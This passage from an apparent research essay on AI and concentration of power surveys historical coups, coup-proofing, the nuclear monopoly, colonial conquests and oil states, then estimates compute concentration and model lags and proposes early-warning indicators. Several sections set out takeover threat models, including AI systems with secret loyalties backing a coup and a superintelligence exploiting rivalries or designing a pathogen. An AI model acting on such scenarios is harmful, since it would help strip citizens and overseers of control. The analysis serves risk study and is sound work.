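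The data also leave out two kinds of cases that matter for the argument about AI. Powell and Thyne exclude plots that nobody carried out, so the figures cannot show how many plotters gave up because they could not find enough allies. They also exclude 52 cases in which a sitting leader seized extra power, as a president with a loyal AI workforce could do.

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts. He treats a coup as a coordination game, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. In his words, quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Officers don't want to fire on their comrades or end up on the losing side, so they try to guess which side the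 rest of the army will join. This is why plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won.

An invented example shows how this could lead an officer to join a coup he dislikes. Suppose he loses 10 if he ends up on the losing side, and his sense of duty makes defending the government worth 2 to him whoever wins. If the coup succeeds with probability p, defending the government is worth 2 − 10p and joining is worth −10(1 − p), so joining is better once p is above 0.6. If his sense of duty were worth 10, he would not do better by joining even if the coup were certain to succeed.

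A minority of soldiers can therefore carry out a successful coup. On episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, describes how a tenth of an army might storm the main buildings, silence the senior commanders and claim general support. Even if most soldiers oppose the coup, each of them sees nobody resisting and is afraid to ask what the others think.

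Singh's theory fits the fact that most coups involve little bloodshed. It also helps to explain why the Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed after three days although the senior officers supported it. His statistical evidence is weaker. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, points out that it relies on two correlations, that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often and that coups succeed more often in countries where earlier ones did. Singh explains the effect of rank by arguing that people believe a general who claims to have the army behind him, but generals may succeed simply because they command more troops. Another problem, which Beth Rabinowitz raises in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, is that soldiers took over Turkey's state broadcaster in 2016 and their coup still failed. She suggests that whether people believe the plotters' announcement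 may depend on how legitimate they already think the government is.

Even if legitimacy or firepower matters more than Singh allows, human plotters still need other people to join them or stand aside. Someone who controlled an automated army could coordinate the whole force with a single instruction, without having to persuade it, so past coups probably understate how easily such a person could seize power. But if the army's developers had trained it to obey the law, a false announcement of victory would not make it switch sides for fear of losing. Davidson thinks that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10 per cent of the AI systems in an army if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. How automated forces act when they are unsure who is in charge could therefore matter as much as whom they obey.

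### Mature democracies

Europe had only 12 of the coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's data, or 2.6 per cent, compared with 169 in Africa and 145 in the Americas. The data are grouped here by region, not by type of government, but they fit Forethought's observation that established democracies rarely have military coups. It is hard to tell whether coups are rare there more because soldiers are loyal or because they expect others to be.

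One of the exceptions shows how much ordinary soldiers matter. In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. An automated army would have no conscripts to appeal to, so the good record of democracies is less reassuring about a future in which machines do the fighting.

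Mature democracies have a worse record against elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power. Davidson cites Venezuela, a democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020, and more recently Hungary, although Hungarian voters removed their government in April 2026. Such leaders have needed legislators, judges and officials to go along with each step, and have had to give them some justification. AI that could do the officials' work would remove part of that constraint, but a leader would still have to deal with the courts and voters until he had taken away their power.

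### How rulers protect themselves from their own armies

Political scientists call the measures a ruler takes to prevent a military coup "coup-proofing". Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. All three filled the most sensitive posts with people bound to the ruler by family, tribe or religion, built a second army to counter the regular one, and had several security agencies watch the army and each other. They also encouraged professional skill in the regular army and spent heavily on all of these measures. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad, who took power in the last of them, was still in office when Quinlivan wrote.

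Quinlivan also calculated how many loyal people such a ruler needs. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, but keeping order by force, as in Northern Ireland during its conflict, may take as many as 20. Asad relied on the Alawites, a religious minority that made up 12 per cent of Syrians. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered only 13.7 per 1,000 people, or 18.4 if men up to 49 had joined too. Even if every Alawite had been completely loyal, Asad would have struggled to hold down the rest of the country by force, so he had to win some support from other groups.

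Loyal AI workforces could remove this limit. This is perhaps the clearest way superintelligence would break with the historical pattern, and it makes the long survival of some narrow regimes a more worrying precedent. Asad's regime also shows the limits of human loyalty. His son inherited it but lost it in December 2024, when rebels took Damascus after much of the army stopped fighting.

It is less clear that a second army prevents coups. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, combined data on security forces in many countries with 16 case studies. She found that balancing the army with other forces makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less frequent, and that creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. As Emily VanMeter notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin could not rule out that rulers create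 new forces because they already expect a coup. Balancing the army with other armed forces also makes a failed coup more likely to turn into a civil war. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, similarly concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing gives rulers more time but leaves the general risk of a coup high.

In De Bruin's cases, rival forces helped stop coups mainly because their members had a reason to resist, since a new regime might demote or disband them, and less because they made it harder for plotters to coordinate. Automated weapons have no such incentive, so proposals to divide them among several commanders or suppliers would reproduce it only if the people in charge of each fleet stood to lose from a coup.

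Most of the protections that this research identifies depend on many people having to cooperate.

| Protection | Whose cooperation a usurper needs | Effect of replacing them with obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within the army | Commanders, who must believe that others will join | One instruction coordinates the whole force |
| Refusal to fire or march | Ordinary soldiers | Nobody is left to refuse |
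| Shortage of trusted followers | Enough guards to control the population | The ruler can buy more machines |
| Rival security forces | Members who fear losing their positions | The machines have no positions to lose |
| Need to run the country afterwards | Officials, managers and workers | The new ruler can do without their skills |

Davidson mentions a military junta in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with how it governed. Unlike this kind of broad social pressure, a rule that several senior officials must approve any use of force depends on only a few people, so automating the army would not in itself weaken it.

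### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not try to rule the world, or even to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. People who doubt that a lead in AI would bring domination can point to this case, but it has several explanations that lead to different predictions.

One is that the United States had too few bombs. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, it had 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. All of them were unassembled, and putting one together took 39 men more than two days. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by Hubert Harmon examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union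 surrender or prevent its army from advancing into Western Europe.

The difficulty of fighting a war also deterred the United States, which had already sent most of its soldiers home. Atomic bombs could destroy cities but not occupy them. Moral and political restraint may have played a part too. Some prominent people favoured using the atomic monopoly, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman instead offered a plan for international control, which the Soviet Union rejected, and he kept the bombs in civilian hands.

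The monopoly also ended sooner than American intelligence expected. In 1949 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet test would probably come in 1953. Soviet physicists were capable of building a bomb themselves, and spies such as Klaus Fuchs had given them details of the American design.

The shortage of bombs is the most convincing explanation for the early years, because it would have held back even a ruthless president. It does not explain why the United States still had not attacked by 1953, when it had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had roughly 100. Not attacking is some evidence of restraint, but by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated, and its army still threatened Western Europe.

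A lead in superintelligence would differ in ways that mostly make this case less reassuring. Its owner could run more copies of the system as soon as it had the computers, without waiting years for plutonium. The systems could also spy, sabotage and administer territory, so the owner might stop a rival's programme without destroying cities. The owner would then have less to lose by using its lead, and restraint is easier when the alternative is a terrible war. If AI research also accelerated sharply, a four-year lead would give a far greater advantage than it did in 1945.

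Diffusion is the exception. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union bomb designs, but it still had to build reactors and factories. Someone who stole a trained AI model would need only the computers to run it. A lead in AI might therefore be easier to lose than the nuclear monopoly was, unless whoever held the lead used the AI to guard it.

### Conquest by small forces

The Spanish conquests are the usual examples of a small group with better technology defeating a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in front of an army of thousands. In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treated these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover and argued that the invaders' technological advantage was modest compared with what advanced AI might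 have.

Disease and divisions among native peoples, as well as technology, helped the Spanish win these wars. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall gives disease and these divisions much more weight than Spanish weapons. In Peru, smallpox had probably killed the previous emperor, and Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother.

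Kokotajlo's third example avoids the problem of disease because it comes from a region that had long shared diseases with Europe. In 1511, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured the rich port of Malacca with about 1,200 men. But the Portuguese took ports and sea routes, not large states. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that they survived in Asia largely by deferring to the much stronger land powers.

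Looking only at famous victories also leads people to overestimate what a small force can do. In 1528 the Spaniard Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four reached Mexico alive. A fair test would count failed expeditions like this one as well as the successes.

The importance of allies weakens the claim that technology was enough, but it may not make the conquests less relevant to AI. Cortés won partly by learning about local rivalries and exploiting them, and a superintelligence skilled at persuasion might do the same with rival governments or political factions. Disease also helped the Spaniards, and a superintelligence would not have to rely on a natural epidemic if it could design one. However, unlike the Aztecs, who had no warning that Spaniards existed, governments today know that other countries are building powerful AI and can watch them do it. Cortés's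 allies could also have deserted him, and people who helped an AI-equipped minority could do the same until it no longer needed them. The conquests show that a small force can sometimes bring down a large state, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how often this happens.

### States that live on oil

The idea of an intelligence curse rests on the claim that rulers who do not depend on their citizens' work or taxes give them less say. Political scientists have tested this claim by studying oil states, which can fund themselves by selling a resource that takes few workers to extract. If the claim is right, countries with more oil should be less democratic than otherwise similar countries.

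Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, controlling for income, religion and other differences. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax little and spend generously, which dampens demands for representation; they can afford larger security forces; and their people are less likely to move into the industrial and service jobs that help citizens organise. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross reported that oil states were 50 per cent more likely than others to be ruled by autocrats.

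Researchers making such comparisons can adjust only for measured differences between countries, and Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases starting before the country produced any oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and in some tests they became more democratic.

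Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and kept much more of the profit, a large share of which had previously gone to foreign companies. When they allowed for that change, they found a harmful effect in Haber and Menaldo's own data. Anar Ahmadov's 2014 review of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found a negative association between oil and democracy overall, although it varied between regions. An effect is therefore more likely than not, but it seems moderate and seems to depend on who receives the money.

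Norway shows how much a country's starting institutions matter. It had given all men the vote by 1898 and women by 1913, and discovered its first major oilfield in 1969. Voters and courts were already strong when oil revenue arrived, and the state saved much of it in a public fund. Most research on the oil curse concerns the survival of dictatorships more than the collapse of established democracies, so it is less relevant to rich democracies that develop AI, which would also start with strong institutions. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state barely needs its taxpayers.

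Even the richest oil states need teachers, builders and soldiers, and several Gulf monarchies hire millions of foreigners to do much of the work. Under full automation, machines would do that work too and the state would depend on people even less, which suggests that the danger would be greater than it has been in oil states. Who received the income would also matter. Oil money usually goes straight to the government, but AI profits might go first to private companies, perhaps in another country. Norway would then be a poor guide, because the government could be short of both money and power.

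The Gulf monarchies also complicate the prediction that people without economic leverage will be poor. Citizens of Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates receive free schooling, health care and often government jobs, but have limited or almost no political power. Most foreign workers there receive much less, although the economy depends on their labour. So being useful does not guarantee good treatment, and rulers may share wealth with people they do not need, especially if those people are few and could cause trouble.

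### Labour, armies and the vote

Automation would threaten democracy more if ordinary people's work and military service helped to win them the vote. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote when they feared revolution. A promise of higher spending would not have satisfied the poor, because elites could break it once the unrest had passed. The vote made the promise believable by giving the poor lasting influence over policy.

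*Who Revolts?* (2019), by Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig, compares opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006 by the social groups that dominated them. Movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle class were more likely to lead to democracy than those dominated by peasants or soldiers, and the result was more robust for industrial workers. Workers in factories, railways and ports can organise easily, and their strikes are expensive.

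But many countries became democratic in other ways. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found conflict over the distribution of wealth in only slightly more than half of the transitions from 1980 to 2000. Other scholars emphasise competition within the elite, in which parties extended the vote to win elections or newly rich groups wanted protection from the state. On these accounts, ordinary workers' leverage was one of several causes, so losing it would do less damage.

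The link between mass armies and democracy is even weaker. Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote", and Britain extended the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions had served in the First World War. Yet Prussia had conscription for a century without becoming a democracy, and the Soviet Union was a dictatorship with one of the largest armies in history. Military service may give people a strong claim to political rights, but a government that controls its soldiers can resist that claim.

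Even if labour and military service helped people win the vote, they will not necessarily lose it when that leverage disappears. Britain, the United States and France had all ended conscription by the early 2000s, and trade unions have shrunk in most rich democracies, but none of these countries took the vote away from ordinary citizens. Once people have political rights, they can use them to defend those rights. This is probably the best historical argument that institutions could survive automation, but it is limited because these citizens still worked, paid taxes and staffed the police and the army, so their governments still needed them. No country has yet shown how long voting rights last when governments can do without nearly all their citizens.

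## Measurements of who controls AI today

Anyone who wanted to replace soldiers and officials with AI would need a great many chips and a model good enough to do the work. Researchers can estimate who has the chips and test the models that companies release. They know far less about unreleased models, and very little about how hard it would be to take control away from whoever has it.

### The concentration index

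Competition regulators usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so the firm with 40 per cent contributes more than half of the score and the firm with 10 per cent contributes a thirtieth. According to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the score approaches zero when a market has many firms of similar size and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce it, which is about 3.3 in this example.

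The example is well above the current US threshold for a highly concentrated market, which the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* sets at 1,800. Regulators pay particular attention to mergers that would add more than 100 points to the score of such a market. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' shares, so the score would rise by 400 if the firms with 20 and 10 per cent merged. These rules date from 2023, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has confirmed that they remain in effect, although Global Legal Post describes the present enforcers as "deal-friendly".

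Regulators use the threshold to judge whether a merger might harm competition, and it has no special meaning for political power. For example, a market split equally among four bakery chains would score 2,500 without raising concerns about democracy.

### Chips and data centres

The table gives recent shares at each stage of AI's hardware supply, with a score calculated from them. Where the sources give only some of the shares, the score is a range or a minimum.

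| What the shares measure | Date | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Undated estimate, cited in 2026 | TSMC about 90% | At least 8,100 |
| AI chips, by value sold | First quarter of 2026 | Nvidia 83% | About 6,900 to 7,200 |
| AI chips, by computing power shipped | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Nvidia 66%, Google 22% | About 4,800 |
| AI compute, by owner | End of 2025 | Google about 25%, five US companies 71% | About 1,150 to 1,700 |
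| AI compute used by five leading developers | December 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26% | About 2,200 |

The figures for manufacture and for value sold come from Stead and Hobbs, who cite them second-hand. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips that other firms design. It depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so the market for those machines would have the maximum concentration score of 10,000.

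The shipment shares come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of five chip designers. It measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip's H100 equivalent is the number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second divided by the number an H100 can perform. Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in that quarter and Google 976,000, while AMD, Amazon and Huawei shipped 579,000 combined.

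The score of 4,800 depends on treating all five companies as competitors in one market. Until 2026 Google was the only direct customer for its own chips, and Amazon puts its chips in its own data centres. A company that wanted to buy chips outright could therefore choose only among Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia supplied 89 per cent of the computing power those three shipped, which gives that smaller market a score of about 8,000.

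Nvidia's share is also larger by value than by computing power, probably because its chips cost much more per unit of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2024 an Nvidia H100 cost $25,000, while Google paid its suppliers about $4,000 for a chip with 93 per cent of the H100's computing power.

Each of these suppliers could delay the production of AI, but that gives them limited power over other people. Nvidia can't make its chips without TSMC and has little say over how customers use the chips they buy. It also depends on those customers, four or five of which provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Governments with authority over the suppliers may have more leverage than the suppliers do. The United States, for example, has used export controls to limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

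Ownership of the installed chips is less concentrated but becoming more so. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, mostly chips of its own design. If the other four companies held equal shares, the five would together score about 1,150 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The most unequal split that keeps Google the largest owner would give about 1,700. By the American standard, ownership of AI compute is moderately concentrated.

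Stead and Hobbs also write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI compute. That share does not fit these estimates, because it would leave Meta and Oracle with about 4 per cent between them, and Epoch AI ranks Meta among the four largest owners. The two-thirds figure may describe the market for cloud services, where those three companies lead.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total. That figure excludes smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. One uncertain estimate puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at more than 100,000, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling reaches the millions needed to close much of the gap with the American companies.

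### Who uses the compute

The companies that own the most compute are often not the ones that build the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence group 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million, so it may have been using more than OpenAI.

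Five equal firms would score 2,000, so a score of 2,200 means the five developers are fairly close to equal. The score exceeds the American threshold mainly because the calculation includes only five firms. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15 per cent, and the five developers' combined share at probably less than half.

Under the simplified rule used earlier, a developer with 10 per cent of the world's compute would need AI more than nine times as good as everyone else's to overpower the rest of the world. With 15 per cent, it would need AI about six times as good. OpenAI's compute grew roughly seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, while the world's total grew about elevenfold, so OpenAI's share rose by roughly half.

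Renting makes it harder to say who controls this compute. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google, and Google owns DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main rivals. SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Anthropic and Google therefore pay part of what they earn to competitors. A tenant decides what to run during its contract, but the supplier could in principle refuse to renew if the tenant was pulling ahead.

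All these figures are estimates from company accounts, analysts' reports and evidence about particular data centres. In most of Epoch's ranges for chip sales, the high end is about twice the low end. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that its researchers assign ownership informally, that outside investors own part of some data centres, and that weeks or months can pass between the delivery of a chip and its first use. The estimates are precise enough to show that Google has several times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined, but not to show which of two similar developers is ahead.

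### How far ahead the best models are

Shares of compute do not measure how much better the leader's model is. One way to estimate this is to measure how long it takes an open-weight model to match a score first reached by a proprietary model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated this lag at about four months.

This is partly reassuring, because if somebody seized control of every proprietary model, everyone else would still have models only a few months behind. At the pace assumed earlier, a four-month lead gives only a 1.6-fold advantage in software, though that advantage could become much larger if AI accelerated research. But the followers would also need hardware to run their models, and hardware is far less evenly divided than software.

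China shows that difference most clearly. Most of the best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which own about a twentieth of the world's AI compute. They can stay close to the best models partly by copying methods and by learning from the published answers of better models. But compute determines how many copies of a model a country can run, as well as how good a model it can train. The five American owners have about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies. If they acted together with software 1.6 times as efficient, they could do about 22 times as much AI work as the Chinese companies. At present they compete with each other as well as with China.

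Benchmarks can also make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers may train a model to do well on familiar tests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind proprietary ones.

An average over many tasks can hide a larger gap in the abilities most useful for seizing power. Hacking is therefore worth measuring separately, and the institute tests it directly. A lag of a given number of months also matters more in a field that moves quickly, so lags in hacking and in, say, translation are not comparable. A model four months behind is half as capable as the leader if ability at the task doubles every four months, but about 79 per cent as capable if it doubles once a year.

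Another measure is how often the lead passes from one company to another. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed at or near the top of most public rankings for about a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since taken the lead from one another repeatedly. This is evidence against the idea that whoever gets ahead in AI stays ahead, at least while people do most of the research. It is weaker evidence that the field is open to newcomers, because the lead has mostly moved among the same few companies.

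In *The AI Regime* (2026), Massimo Moggi, an affiliate of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, argues that there are few leading AI companies because developers improve AI mainly by using more compute and data. This raises the cost of entry, and the companies that invested early can use what they learned to improve the next generation of AI. On this view, concentration is part of the technology's normal development, and ordinary competition would not remove it.

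Moggi's argument explains control of hardware better than control of models. If scale were decisive, Chinese developers with so little compute should have fallen much further behind. But his account allows for frequent changes of leader, since a few companies can compete fiercely with each other while keeping everyone else out. He also warns that high revenue per employee at these companies may reflect the prices they can charge for access to their systems, rather than higher output per worker.

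### Models that companies have not released

All public comparisons of models are seriously limited because they cover only released models, and developers usually have better ones in-house that they haven't yet released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it. In July 2025, it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it did not plan to release a model that good at mathematics for several months.

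The delay between developing a model and releasing it adds to the leader's advantage. If a developer's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one, and open-weight models are four months behind the public one, then people using open-weight models are ten months behind the developer. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the developer's software is about 3.2 times as efficient as theirs, rather than the 1.6 times implied by the four-month gap alone.

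Withholding models can even shrink the public gap. If the same developer releases nothing for three months while everyone keeps working at the old pace, open-weight models come within one month of its public model but stay ten months behind its internal one. An observer who relied on rankings would think competition was increasing. Restricted releases, including those of 2026, therefore make public measures least reliable when a company has a model it considers too dangerous to sell.

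Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute from its electricity use, but not how the developer divides that compute between customers and its own researchers. Epoch's estimate that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025 relies on reported figures. Even with a correct estimate of the split, outsiders would not know whether the research had produced anything, and a developer can improve a model substantially with methods that can't be detected from its electricity use.

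Some regulators get a little more information. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law exempts these summaries from public disclosure, and they don't measure a developer's lead.

### Attempts to measure power itself

A company's share of compute is a resource, and political scientists have long warned against equating resources with power. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), propose to measure the relationships between actors instead. They follow Robert Dahl in studying power over others. For each pair of actors, A and B, their index would record six aspects of A's power over B:

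- bases, the resources A can draw on, such as money, data or legal authority
- means, the ways A uses those resources, such as passing a law or withholding a service
- scope, the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect
- degree, how much A changes the probability that B acts in a certain way
- the cost to A of exerting influence
- the cost to B of complying

Degree comes closest to measuring power directly. If a licensing law raised the chance that a developer admitted inspectors from 20 to 90 per cent, the government's power over that decision would have a degree of 70 percentage points. The same government might have almost no power over what the developer chose to research.

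Kim and colleagues start with four groups: academia, civil society, government and the technology sector. Each can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relationships and 72 entries. If they divided the technology sector into ten companies, there would be 13 actors and 156 relationships. They have not filled in any of the entries with data. Their paper concentrates on the first of the ten steps that the OECD recommends for building an index, which is to develop a theory of what to measure. For the other steps, they propose several rounds of anonymous surveys in which experts from all four groups would agree on indicators and sources.

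They provisionally judge that the largest disparities are between the technology sector and everyone else, and that the technology sector is gaining. They infer this from trends such as rising private investment, so for now the judgement rests on the kind of evidence about resources that they want to improve on.

The design would also miss some of the outcomes that matter most here. It treats power as a relation between human actors, so it could not measure power that passed to AI systems. It focuses on exercised power, so it could miss the more dangerous case of a ruler who could overrule everyone but had not yet done so. If government is counted as a single actor, the index would not change when a president took over the functions of the courts and legislature. More detailed categories could solve that last problem but would require many more entries.

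Other researchers have tried to define human power mathematically. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm to base 2 of the number of distinct outcomes an agent can bring about. A citizen who can bring about eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, which falls to 1 bit if a ruler blocks six of them. The definition makes loss of power measurable in principle, but it counts every outcome equally, so a person choosing among 16 breakfast cereals scores higher than one choosing between two governments.

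Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham (2025) developed a measure that depends on how well people could achieve a wide range of possible goals, and that is lower when power is unequal. A simple way to penalise inequality is to add up the square roots of people's chances of success. If two people each have a 50 per cent chance of achieving their goals, the total is 1.41. If one has a 90 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent, the average is the same but the total falls to 1.26. Heitzig and Potham intend their measure as an objective for AI systems. Computing it requires a model of what everyone could do and how the world would respond, which is feasible for a small simulated environment but far from feasible for a country.

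Only scattered indicators exist for the slow loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, but there are no established statistics for either. National accounts record labour's share of income, and tax data show how much a state depends on its workers for revenue. Personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of tax revenue in OECD countries. A steep fall in that proportion would be a bad sign, but it would come only after workers had lost their income.

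### Control within a company and the chance of reversing it

Market shares count each company as one actor, but the argument about human takeover depends heavily on who makes the decisions within each company. Political scientists measure power in formal votes with the Banzhaf index, which counts how often each voter could turn a winning coalition into a losing one by leaving it. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the votes, and a decision needs 51. The largest shareholder is essential to all three winning coalitions, and each of the others is essential to only one. By this measure, the holder of 49 per cent has no more power than the holder of 1 per cent.

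Meta is an even more extreme case, because Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of the shares but has around 60 per cent of the votes. His shares carry extra voting rights, so he can win any ordinary shareholder vote alone. The table of compute shares does not measure this control, and Meta's position in it would be the same if a thousand shareholders had equal votes.

Formal votes can also be a misleading measure of who controls a company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The staff had no vote, but the company was worth little without them. If AI did their work, the board or chief executive could ignore them, and no published measure of the AI industry would show the change. To detect it, an auditor would need to know who can give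 instructions to the strongest internal models, whether anyone else sees those instructions, and who can revoke that access.

A customer's ability to resist its supplier is just as hard to infer from market shares. It depends on how long the customer could manage without the supplier and whether a substitute exists. A hospital that uses one supplier's AI for scheduling can go back to spreadsheets within a week, but a tax authority that has dismissed its staff and lost its old software cannot go back that quickly, even if its supplier has only 15 per cent of the market. A government could test its own dependence by running an essential service on a rival supplier's model for two weeks.

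Reversibility is even harder to measure, because nobody knows whether an arrangement can be undone until somebody seriously tries. A low concentration score gives no assurance of it. If a government merged the five leading developers into a single project, their score would rise from 2,200 to 10,000 as soon as the merger took effect. A high score doesn't prove permanence either, since courts sometimes break up monopolies. Stead and Hobbs's test for extreme concentration requires entrenchment, which the existing numbers barely measure.

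### Which indicators would give the earliest warning

How early an indicator changes depends on where it lies in the chain from research to power. An invented example shows a possible order. In January, a developer finds that its AI can do most of its research. By March, AI systems doing research are using most of its experimental compute, and the number of people allowed to use its newest model has fallen from 3,000 to 40. Its products stay the same, so its public rankings and market share do too. Its revenue rises in the autumn, when it releases a much better product. The effects appear in wage and tax statistics a year or more after that.

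If AI made research ten times faster, as in the earlier calculation, the developer would make 30 months of ordinary progress in three months. Annual statistics would then arrive too late to prevent anything, and even quarterly reports would be slow.

| Indicator | Change that would be a warning | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that AI researchers use for experiments | A rapid rise at one developer | The developer |
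| People with access to the best internal model | A fall to a small group, especially without independent oversight | The developer |
| Gap between internal and released models | A widening gap in hacking, persuasion or AI research | The developer, and sometimes official testers |
| One developer's share of world compute | Growth much faster than the world total, or rivals losing their contracts | Researchers, with wide margins of error |
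| Lag of released models | A lag that lengthens for several generations | Anyone |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from work | A steep and lasting fall | Governments, after a long delay |

The earliest indicators are the most likely to cause false alarms. A developer may restrict access to a model to protect it from spies, and a rise in automated research may bring little progress if experiments remain the bottleneck. Restricted access and a rise in automated research would be more worrying together than either alone, particularly if the developer also began to delay its releases. Inspectors could check all three from internal records without learning how the models work, which might make companies less reluctant to share those records.

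Large data centres take many months to build and need so much electricity that they are hard to hide, so an attempt to gain a lasting advantage through hardware should be visible well before the machines are running. Measurements of compute would not reveal a sudden breakthrough in software, however. A developer that already had enough machines could gain a lasting advantage through software alone, and outsiders might see no change until it used what it had built.

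## Experiments on how AI models treat power

Experiments can test what AI models do when they have a chance to gain power or help somebody else gain it, while measurements of the AI industry show only who has the chips and the best models. Researchers can put a model in a simulated workplace and see whether it stays within its limits, ask it to help someone take power, or have it argue with people. They can also train a loyalty into a model and see whether auditors find it. Most of the useful experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and all of them study models well short of superintelligence.

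### Taking access that nobody granted

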